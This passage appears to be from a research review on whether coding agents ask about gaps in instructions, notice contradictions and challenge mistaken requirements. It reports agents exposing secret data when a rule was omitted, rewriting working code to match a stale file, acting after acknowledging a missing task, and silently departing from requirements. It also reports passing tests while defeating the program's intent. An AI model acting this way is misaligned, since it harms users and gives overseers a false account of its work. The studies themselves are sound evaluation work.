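An agent with good judgement would ask about most of the critical deletions and few of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of its runs on these tasks, so it must have failed to ask about most of the critical deletions. When it could not ask, it still solved 79% of the tasks, including at least 10 of the 31 that were supposed to be impossible, so whether a deletion matters depends partly on how well the agent guesses.

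GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better when it could ask, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

There is some evidence that an agent can weigh the importance of missing information against the user's time. On another set of tasks, Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was either waiting to answer questions or very busy. It asked an average of 0.99 questions per run when the information deleted from the instruction was critical and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when the deletion was harmless and the user was busy.

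Agents that notice a problem don't always ask about it. Trinh and colleagues searched the written reasoning in failed runs and found that in 45% of one broad class of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. The GPT models more often acted on a wrong belief without any sign of doubt.

### Asking well and using the answer

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested the last two steps by requiring every agent to ask something. Llama asked 2.6 questions per issue on average, but many, such as whether any workarounds existed, were too general to help. DeepSeek-v2 asked about details of the code that a user often wouldn't know. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much from 4 questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from 6.

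With answers from the simulated user, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many shortened issues as complete ones. The figure was about 80% for the two older Claude models, 59% for DeepSeek-v2 and 54% for Llama. Some agents didn't act on useful answers. For example, Qwen 3 Coder would get a file's location from the user and then search for the file anyway.

For the models from late 2025, the most common fault was poorly worded questions. A language model that reviewed the runs for Pu and colleagues flagged this in 45 to 97% of the runs with questions, usually because the agent had packed several questions into one. This fault is mild, since most people would prefer one message with three questions to three interruptions. Failing to use the answer was much less common, at 7 to 15%.

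### How much could questions recover?

Huang and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and controls what it sees. With three attempts at each version of each task, this came to 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent finished the task without breaking a rule, including rules that its version of the instructions left out.

The gains from clarification are estimates because nobody answered the agents' questions. When an agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues replaced that run's result with the average for the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. Of every 100 runs with a missing goal, about 32 included a question, and about 30 of those had failed. The same systems succeeded at those tasks about 80% of the time with complete instructions, which gives about 24 extra successes.

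| What was wrong with the instruction | Runs in which the agent asked | Success without an answer | Estimated success with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

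The success rate with complete instructions was 76.5%. The estimated gain, averaged over ambiguous and missing goals, is about 15 points, which still leaves success at less than half that rate. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes the answer supplies everything that was missing and the agent then works as if it had known this from the start. Agents that receive real answers usually do worse than this, as the results with the older models show.

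When a constraint was ambiguous or missing, agents followed the rules in about 26% of runs, and clarification would raise that to only an estimated 30%. They usually finished the work, so a user who checked only the result would have seen nothing wrong. When the constraint was missing, one model and harness combination exposed secret or internal data in 134 of 141 runs, compared with one run when the instructions were complete.

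Agents succeeded in none of the 2,880 runs, which suggests that these tasks steer them towards the forbidden material once the rule is gone. Ordinary omissions are probably less dangerous. It is also debatable whether an agent does wrong by breaking a rule that nobody mentioned, although a careful worker wouldn't open a file of master passwords that the job doesn't require.

The harness had a large effect on how often agents asked. Agents in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5 to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. DeepSeek's V4 Pro asked in 47% of runs in NullClaw and 3% in another harness, OpenClaw. GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (11%) than in OpenClaw (19%), so an ask rate applies to a specific pairing of model and harness.

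One small OpenAI model asked the user questions three times as often in OpenAI's own Codex harness as in OpenCode. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* suggests this may be because some harnesses include a tool for asking the user and others don't, but the study didn't test that explanation.

### Asking when nothing is missing

An agent could catch every gap by asking about everything, but its user would soon stop reading the questions. There are fewer results on false alarms than on missed gaps, and the clearest come from the older models. With mild encouragement to ask, these models asked questions on 0 to 46% of complete issues. With strong encouragement, the range was 0 to 93%.

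Pu and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its runs on a set of 100 tool-use tasks. In 20 of those tasks the deleted information wasn't needed, so GPT-5.2 must have asked in most of the runs on those tasks too. The language model that reviewed the runs flagged unnecessary questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included questions, compared with 8 to 22% for the other models. GPT-5.2 also gained the most from asking on the coding tasks.

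In mid-2026, Huang and colleagues found that agents asked about incomplete tasks most often in the NullClaw harness, 17 percentage points more than in the other harnesses. Agents in NullClaw also asked about complete tasks more often, by about 6 points. The increase was larger for incomplete tasks, so NullClaw did more than make agents ask at random.

Even when a task has several real gaps, models ask many questions that are not about them. In the coding tasks by Trinh and colleagues, 43% to 74% of questions, depending on the model, did not concern a planted gap. These figures overstate how many questions were useless, because the simulated colleague replied "irrelevant question" to anything outside a fixed list, and a human colleague might have answered some of those questions usefully.

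Agents also ask for things they could look up. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted how often an agent got a file's location from the user when it could have found the file by searching the code. This happened in 9 to 31% of issues, depending on the model, and in 12% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models solved more issues when they had the location, so these questions can help, but they shift work from the agent to the user.

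### When is a question worth the interruption?

Pu and colleagues say that an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the answer exceeds the cost of asking. In its simplest form, the rule is to ask when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L is the cost of a wrong guess, and c is the cost of interrupting someone. The rule assumes that the person knows the answer and that the agent uses it.

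Suppose the agent is 80% sure that "14 days" means calendar days, so p, the chance of a wrong guess, is 0.2. In the version of the shop that stores the deadline once, a wrong guess takes 5 hours to repair after launch, so the expected loss from guessing is 1 hour. If answering a question takes the owner 15 minutes, including the time to get back to other work, the agent should ask. It should ask whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 5% (0.25 hours ÷ 5 hours). In the version that stores the deadline in 12 places, the repair takes 20 hours and the threshold is just over 1%.

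The instruction may also leave out the colour of the "Cancel" button. If the agent guesses, it has an even chance of choosing the wrong colour, which would take 10 minutes to change later. The expected loss is 5 minutes, so the question isn't worth a separate interruption. But if the agent is already asking about the deadline and one more question takes the owner only 2 minutes, it should ask about the colour too.

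The rule doesn't help an agent that is wrongly confident, because the rule relies on the agent's own estimate of its chance of error. If the agent estimates only a 1% chance that it has misread the deadline, it will calculate an expected loss of 3 minutes and won't ask.

False alarms and misses can be compared in the same way. Suppose that 20 of the 100 instructions a team gives an agent have a serious gap, that every question takes 15 minutes, and that every missed gap leads to a wrong guess. The next table uses the error rates measured for two older models when they were told that asking is critical.

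| Policy | Questions | Missed gaps | Total cost if a wrong guess costs 1 hour | Total cost if a wrong guess costs 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 20 | 20 hours | 100 hours |
| Always ask | 100 | 0 | 25 hours | 25 hours |
| Ask as Llama 3.1 did | 93 | 1 | 25 hours | 29 hours |
| Ask as Claude Sonnet 4 did | 19 | 4 | 8 hours | 23 hours |

Asking every time is almost as good as asking selectively when a wrong guess takes 5 hours to fix. If the fix takes only 1 hour, asking every time is worse than never asking, and being able to tell which instructions are incomplete saves more than half the total time. Unnecessary questions will therefore matter more if agents make repairs faster.

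The results with busy and patient users can show roughly how much an extra question helps. Pu and colleagues measured how much further Claude Sonnet 4.5 got across 300 runs when it could ask questions.

| What the agent heard about the user | Questions asked | Gain in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Busy with other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
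| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |

The agent asked 62 more questions under "nothing" than under "very busy", which added 6.6 points over 300 runs, or about a third of a task per question. The next 80 questions added 2.3 points, or less than a tenth of a task each. If finishing a task is worth an hour, each of those 62 questions was worth about 19 minutes and each of the next 80 about 5. If each interruption takes 15 minutes, the agent's usual behaviour was about right for these tasks. The differences are small enough that chance could have affected them.

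### How often agents ask in practice

The best data from ordinary use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it.

Under the rule, an agent should ask more on harder tasks, since they offer more chances to guess wrong and wrong guesses waste more work. But harder tasks also take more steps, so an agent that stopped at random to ask questions would ask more often on them too. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

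In 13% of the stops, the agent asked the user to clarify a vague or incomplete request. In another 35%, it offered a choice between approaches, which it may have done because the instruction left a gap or simply as a courtesy. The rest included requests for test results, passwords and permission. When users interrupted the agent, their most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The agent might have prevented some of those interruptions by asking.

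In Anthropic's data, new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, so the agent probably asked questions in more than 5% of turns. In the SWE-chat sessions, it asked in only about 3%. The two datasets cover different users, and Anthropic's count may include stops that SWE-chat would not have labelled as questions. Anthropic also used Claude to do its labelling, and it has an interest in the result because it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks.

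Counting an agent's questions misses the gaps it fills without asking. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and what would count as finished, and Claude made the other 30%. Some of Claude's decisions probably filled gaps the user never noticed, while others were choices the user was happy to leave to the agent.

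### Training agents to ask

Ordinary training for coding agents rewards correct results, so an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly scores as well as one that asks about it. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward for asking good questions. Each question about a planted gap earned 0.3 points, and each irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1. At the end of the task, the model earned up to 1 more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found.

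The points for single questions follow a version of the rule for when to ask. A question gains points on average if it has more than a 25% chance of concerning a real gap, because at 25% the expected reward (0.25 × 0.3) equals the expected penalty (0.75 × 0.1). The reward at the end lowers that threshold. Someone who wanted an agent that asks fewer questions could raise the penalty.

After training on 120 tasks, the model found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and completed more of 30 new tasks. A model trained only on database queries also improved at coding tasks, and one trained only on coding tasks improved at database queries. This suggests that the models learned a general ability to notice gaps. But every task in the benchmark has at least three gaps, so the model never practised on a complete instruction. It may have learned to expect gaps in every instruction, and the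 experiment couldn't detect this.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) takes the consequences of a wrong guess into account more directly. It measures which kinds of missing information affect whether an agent completes a software task, then trains a model to ask about those kinds.

Another training method, *CLEAT* (2026), was tested on IN3, a collection of both vague and complete instructions. The trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering in about 84% of all cases. CLEAT was the best of the methods compared.

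## Do coding agents notice that an instruction is wrong?

An instruction can be complete and still wrong, such as "Refund within 40 days" when the owner needs 14. An agent can object to it only by comparing it with other information, and the information it needs depends on the error.

| What is wrong | Refund example | What the agent has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| The text contradicts itself | Refund within 14 calendar days; on another page, send all refunds on the first of the month | Two parts of the text |
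| The text is false about the system | "Use the existing deadline function, which counts calendar days", when the function counts working days | The text and the code |
| The text asks for the wrong thing | Refund within 40 days, or only when the customer presses "Cancel" | The text and the owner's purpose |

An agent can also notice an error and not report it. Given two contradictory refund rules, it might implement one and say the job is finished without mentioning the contradiction. The owner would then be as unaware of the problem as if the agent had missed it.

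### Finding contradictions in the text

The two refund rules in the table conflict for only some orders. If a customer cancels on 20 June, a payment on 1 July satisfies both rules. If the customer cancels on 3 June, the same payment is two weeks late. A reader who doesn't picture a particular order could easily miss the conflict.

Early tests used short programming exercises. *HumanEvalComm* (2024) uses problems from an older benchmark, rewritten by hand to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, to test how well models communicate about them. Most earlier benchmarks did not let models ask questions. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (2025) describes a larger set of 1,800 coding problems with faulty premises, but its main example has key terms removed, which makes it closer to a test of missing information.

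Contradictions are harder to find in a long document, where the two statements may be many pages apart. Mahbub and colleagues tested GPT-4 on sets of requirements in 2024, and 41 to 61% of the problems it reported were real, according to *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026). *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) cites work in which GPT-4 found incomplete requirements more reliably than inconsistent or ambiguous ones.

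Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 5, on the OpenAI Model Spec. The Spec sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, so its rules are not software requirements, but it is long and is often revised. The researchers split it into 405 rules, which form more than 80,000 pairs. They gave Opus 5 the text in several ways, and two reviewers checked every contradiction it reported.

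| How the model received the document | Reported | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, working as a coding agent | 9 | 0 |
| All at once, in a single prompt | 16 | 0 |
| One section at a time, with evidence required | 10 | 1 |
| Related rules grouped together, no evidence required | 221 | 3 |
| Related rules grouped together, with evidence required | 13 | 5 |

As evidence of a conflict, the model had to describe a concrete situation in which both rules apply, explain why no response could satisfy both, and show that nothing else in the document settles the conflict. For the refund rules, the situation would be an order cancelled on 3 June. Without this requirement, most false reports came from apparent conflicts that an exception or example elsewhere in the document resolved.

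In one of the confirmed contradictions, a user asks the model to add comments to some code and return only the code. If the code contains a syntax error, one rule requires the model to leave alone anything the user didn't ask it to change, while another calls for code that runs. Another of the five is more debatable. One rule allows polite reassurance and another forbids flattery, but a model can obey both by not offering reassurance.

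These results measure precision but not recall, the share of all real problems that the model finds, because nobody knows how many contradictions the document contains. Low precision is also partly a sign of a careful document, because a model that reads 80,000 pairs will raise some false alarms, and these can outnumber the real conflicts if there are only a handful. The same model would have higher precision on a specification with many contradictions.

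A coding agent normally receives its instructions all at once and isn't asked to look for contradictions. The two whole-document results, with no confirmed contradictions in 25 reports, are therefore closer to ordinary use than the grouped method. But a typical instruction is far shorter than the Model Spec, so its contradictions should be easier to find.

### Acting on a conflicting description

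In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied whether an agent asks about a contradiction during its work. They used WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to find and buy a product, and edited the descriptions so that two attributes conflicted. One specified a size of both 5ft 3in × 7ft 5in and 7ft 8in. The agents could ask questions, and a relevant one would get them the original description.

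Four of the five models asked no questions in 150 attempts each, and the fifth, Qwen3-32B, asked none in 76% of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol bought the right product in 36% of attempts with the original descriptions and 31% with the conflicting ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 41% to 25%, and Qwen3.5-Plus from 24% to 8%. The two smaller Qwen models almost never succeeded with either version.

The agents may have overlooked the conflict, or seen it and chosen a size anyway. Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that agents can notice a problem and still act. They replaced the whole task description with "xxxx" partway through a task, asked the model to write out its analysis, and let it either act or ask a question. DeepSeek acted in 960 of 1,000 shopping responses. In 920 of those, it acknowledged that the requirements were missing or unclear and then took an action that depended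 on them.

Qwen3.5-Plus did something similar while shopping for curtains. With no task to consult, it treated its own earlier selection of grey as evidence that the user wanted grey, and it bought the curtains. GPT-5.6 Sol acted about as often as DeepSeek but acknowledged the problem in only 1.4% of its actions. Its written analyses were far shorter, so the low rate doesn't show that it noticed the problem less often.

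The models acted more often when the next step was obvious. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, an agent that has picked up an object and walked to a shelf will naturally put the object there. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses in such situations, and in 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a place.

Liu and colleagues think that training may encourage models to continue a familiar sequence of actions instead of checking the task. Both methods predict the correct next action in recorded examples, so a model trained on them can learn either one. When the researchers trained seven small models on such examples, the models' attention to the task description generally fell. The models also became more likely to repeat the recorded action when the researchers had changed the task to make that action wrong. For Qwen3-8B on household tasks, the share of responses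 that repeated the wrong action rose from 0.6% to 14.3%. Another model, which had learned to restate the task before acting, correctly wrote that two mobile phones belonged in the safe and then put one in a drawer.

Their proposed remedy changes the training. For each example, they compare how poorly the model predicts the recorded response under a similar but different task with how poorly it predicts it under the real one:

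ratio = prediction error with the wrong task ÷ prediction error with the real task

A ratio near 1 means the task makes little difference to the model. The method penalises the model whenever the ratio falls below its value at the start of training. Qwen3-8B averaged 47.6% success on unfamiliar kinds of task with this penalty, compared with 42.5% after ordinary training. None of these tasks involved programming, and the models in the training experiments were much smaller than the coding agents people use.

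### Statements that the code contradicts

A coding agent can check a claim about the software by reading the relevant code. If the shop's instructions describe the deadline function as counting calendar days, the agent can read the function and see that it counts working days. But the agent can't tell from the code which of the two the owner wants.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI on 40 projects whose standing instructions, in an AGENTS.md file, contradicted the existing code. When the agents had to choose between the two, Claude Code followed the code 7.5% of the time and Codex CLI 0.8%. Adding one sentence raised these figures to 94.4% and 88.3%, and both agents then reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs.

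Such a large change from one sentence suggests that the agents could already compare the file with the code, but by default had no reason to do so or to follow the code over the file. Following the file isn't always a mistake, since developers may describe how they want new code to look before they change the old code. But in 20 of 80 runs without the sentence, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Claude Code never rewrote existing code, with or without the sentence.

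A bug report can also be false about the system if developers have already fixed the bug. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), agents received reports like this along with the full history of the code and a working copy to test. They made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65% of cases. The wording of the instruction made a difference, as the share of cases in which the agent correctly left the code alone shows:

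| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report, with no order to edit | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| An explicit order to edit the code and fix the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| A request to reproduce the bug | 65.5% | 47.5% |

Asking the agents to reproduce the bug should have exposed the error, since the bug no longer occurs. But the request had almost no effect on Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini more likely to change the code. This suggests that an agent can collect evidence against an instruction and still carry it out.

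Agents also differ in how they respond when a user insists on a false claim. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes scenarios in which the project's own documentation contradicts the user. Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction every time, and Claude Code never did. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along silently in three of six replies in Google's own Gemini CLI and in all six in OpenCode, so the software around the model affected the result. Six replies is a tiny sample, since an agent that stayed silent a third of the time would still have about a 9% chance of speaking up in all six.

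### Changing a requirement without telling anyone

An agent that sees a problem with a requirement may build something else without saying so. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark from 2025, makes this easy to detect by giving agents tests that contradict the written task. An agent can't satisfy both, so if its code passes the tests, it has departed from the task. A careful programmer would stop and report the conflict.

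Agents can depart from a requirement even when there is no test to pass. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes cases where an agent considers a choice that meets a requirement, then settles on one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. Wang and Zhang call this "specification satisficing". "Satisficing" is an older term for accepting an option that seems good enough.

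One task involved cattrs, a Python library that converts data into structured objects. If some fields failed to convert, a function had to repair them with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning the ones that had converted correctly. The agent first planned to touch only the failed fields. It then switched to a design that could overwrite the correct ones, writing that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". Its program failed 2 of 69 tests.

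Wang and Zhang gave agents 113 long programming tasks and asked them to report such choices just before writing any code. The refund examples in this table are invented and assume a rule that refunds must arrive within 14 calendar days.

| Agent's reason | Refund example | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement can mean something else | "Arrive" could mean that the shop has sent the payment | 36 | 77 |
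| Some cases won't come up | Nobody will cancel just before a bank holiday | 22 | 95 |
| A weaker version will do | Most refunds will arrive in time | 19 | 32 |
| It conflicts with another requirement | The shop also wants monthly payments, so the deadline can slip | 13 | 23 |

Luna reported at least one such choice in 61 tasks and DeepSeek in 105. Two other AI models labelled the reports, and one researcher checked only the cases where those two models disagreed. Some reports were about choices the agent had not yet settled.

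The wording of Wang and Zhang's request seemed to matter. They posed as the people who wrote the task and might revise it, and asked the agent for advice on what to change. In a later message, they admitted that this wasn't true and told the agent to check each reported choice against the original text. The numbers of tasks passed are calculated from the published percentages for one run with Luna.

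| What the agent received before coding | Tasks passed, out of 113 |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 49 |
| A direct question about departures from the requirements, then the recheck | 49 |
| A request to look for mistakes in its plan | 50 |
| The request for advice, without the recheck | 54 |
| The request for advice, then the recheck | 56 |

Wang and Zhang's explanation is that an agent doesn't regard a choice it has accepted as a mistake, so it has nothing to report when asked directly. When asked for advice, it can describe the same choice as a comment on the text. Over four runs, the full method raised Luna's average pass rate from 44% to 50%, a gain that chance can't easily explain. The difference between asking directly and asking for advice is less certain, because each was run only once and results for the same method usually varied by about three tasks between runs.

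In practice, the trick wouldn't require deceiving the worker, because a planner who is willing to revise a subgoal can honestly say so and ask what should change. But many of the resulting comments would be wrong. Wang and Zhang did not plant any faults in the requirements, and in the cattrs task the agent defended its choice by calling a fairly clear phrase ambiguous. Luna reported conflicting requirements in 12 tasks that it then rechecked, and it went on to pass six of them, so the tested requirements in those six could be met together. The study shows that agents can disclose how they depart from a text, but it doesn't test whether they can recognise a faulty one.

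### When the requirement itself is mistaken

To question the 40-day deadline, an agent needs some idea of what the owner wanted. Shefa and colleagues come closest to measuring whether models can detect this kind of error, although their models didn't build anything. The models reviewed 13 requirements for a small robotic device on the International Space Station. They had some information about the device's purpose, because they received a description of the problem and of how people would use the device. Three of the researchers agreed on the faults in each requirement, using criteria from the International Council on Systems Engineering. One criterion was correctness, which is whether the requirement accurately represents the need behind it.

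Across 100 runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had a median recall of 33% and a median precision of 48%. It typically found half of the ambiguous requirements but only 11% of the incorrect ones, and it missed every unnecessary requirement in every run. GPT-5 had the highest recall of the ten models, at 47%, with a precision of 39%. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.5, for example, found only 30% of the faults.

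The result for incorrect requirements fits the idea that purpose is the hardest thing to check, but it is based on very few cases. The published rates imply nine incorrect requirements and only one unnecessary one. Opus 4.7 rarely labelled any requirement "incorrect", rightly or wrongly, so it may have flagged some of these problems under another label, which would count as a miss. Shefa and colleagues also gave the models a single basic prompt and judged requirements one at a time, so these figures don't measure how well the models detect contradictions between requirements. On a rougher set of requirements that engineering students wrote in 20 minutes, GPT-5's recall rose to 61%.

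*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) argues that no amount of checking against a document can solve this problem. Written requirements are only a partial record of what people want, and the paper calls the difference the "requirement gap". A mathematical proof that a program meets its requirements doesn't narrow this gap, because the proof takes the requirements as given. Adding AI reviewers doesn't help much either if they all read the same document.

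They give several reasons why nobody can generally certify that the gap is closed. People know things that they don't think to write down, and they often find it easier to judge a particular result than to state a general rule. People also discover what they want by using the software. A shop owner, for instance, may not realise that large refunds need human approval until an agent pays out the first four-figure one. Nobody can review every situation in advance, and an AI model that predicts the owner's judgements could match every past judgement and still get the next one wrong.

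In the main example, an AI system made a data storage program six times faster, and the program passed every correctness test. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program regenerated the data on request and never stored it. The requirements did not include keeping the data people put in, because that seemed too obvious to mention.

Krentsel and colleagues accept that, in narrow cases, a requirement can cover everything people care about. For a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, "output (x + y) mod 256" is enough if people care only about the sum. A complete requirement for refunds is harder to write because refunds involve customers, banks and laws, all of which can change.

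### Can an agent work out the purpose?

Their argument shows that nobody can be sure a specification contains everything its owner wants, whether the programmer is a person or an AI, but an agent may still notice a particular mistake. It might know that the law where the shop operates requires refunds within 14 days, and question the 40. It might also find a screen for telephone orders in the shop's code and ask why only the website's "Cancel" button triggers a refund. In both cases, the agent would have inferred enough of the purpose from context to raise the problem.

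Some evidence weighs against relying on coding agents to notice a wrong instruction. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other AI agents for 25 jobs. The builders had a written requirement and a handful of example cases, and hidden cases then tested the whole requirement. No builder came close to meeting the requirement. One common failure was fitting the program too closely to the visible examples. The requirements were not faulty, so the task was easier than working out the purpose behind a mistaken instruction. But building a whole agent is difficult for other reasons, so a builder could understand the purpose and still fail.

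An agent that can show the owner what an instruction would do doesn't have to infer the instruction's purpose. Krentsel and colleagues recommend prototypes, boundary cases, and reviewers who look for programs that satisfy the requirements but defeat their intent. For the 40-day rule, the agent could write, "A customer who cancels on 1 June may not get their money until 11 July. Is that right?" The owner could answer in seconds without rereading the specification.

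This can work even when the agent knows little about the shop. Suppose it lists who might cancel an order (the customer, the shop or the courier), how (website, telephone or email) and when (before or after dispatch). That gives 18 cases, including the telephone customer who gets no refund, and the owner could check them all in three minutes at ten seconds each. The method fails if the list leaves out a detail that matters. These cases don't include the size of the refund, so they wouldn't reveal that the owner wants to approve large refunds.

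A planner can also make a mistaken subgoal easier to detect by passing on the aim behind it. "Refund when the customer presses Cancel" is coherent by itself. If the worker is also given the aim, "Every customer who cancels before dispatch should get their money back", it can see that the two conflict once it thinks of a customer who cancels by telephone. Comparing two sentences should be much easier than guessing what the owner wants or searching 80,000 pairs of rules. But the worker still has to make the comparison and report the conflict, and four of the five models in the shopping tests never asked about conflicts as plain as two different sizes.

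No published experiment appears to have tested whether coding agents challenge a coherent but mistaken subgoal. The studies of reviewing, false bug reports and outdated files each cover part of the problem, but in the last two the code reveals the error. A direct test would also need correct subgoals, because an agent that objects to everything would catch every mistake but be useless to its planner.
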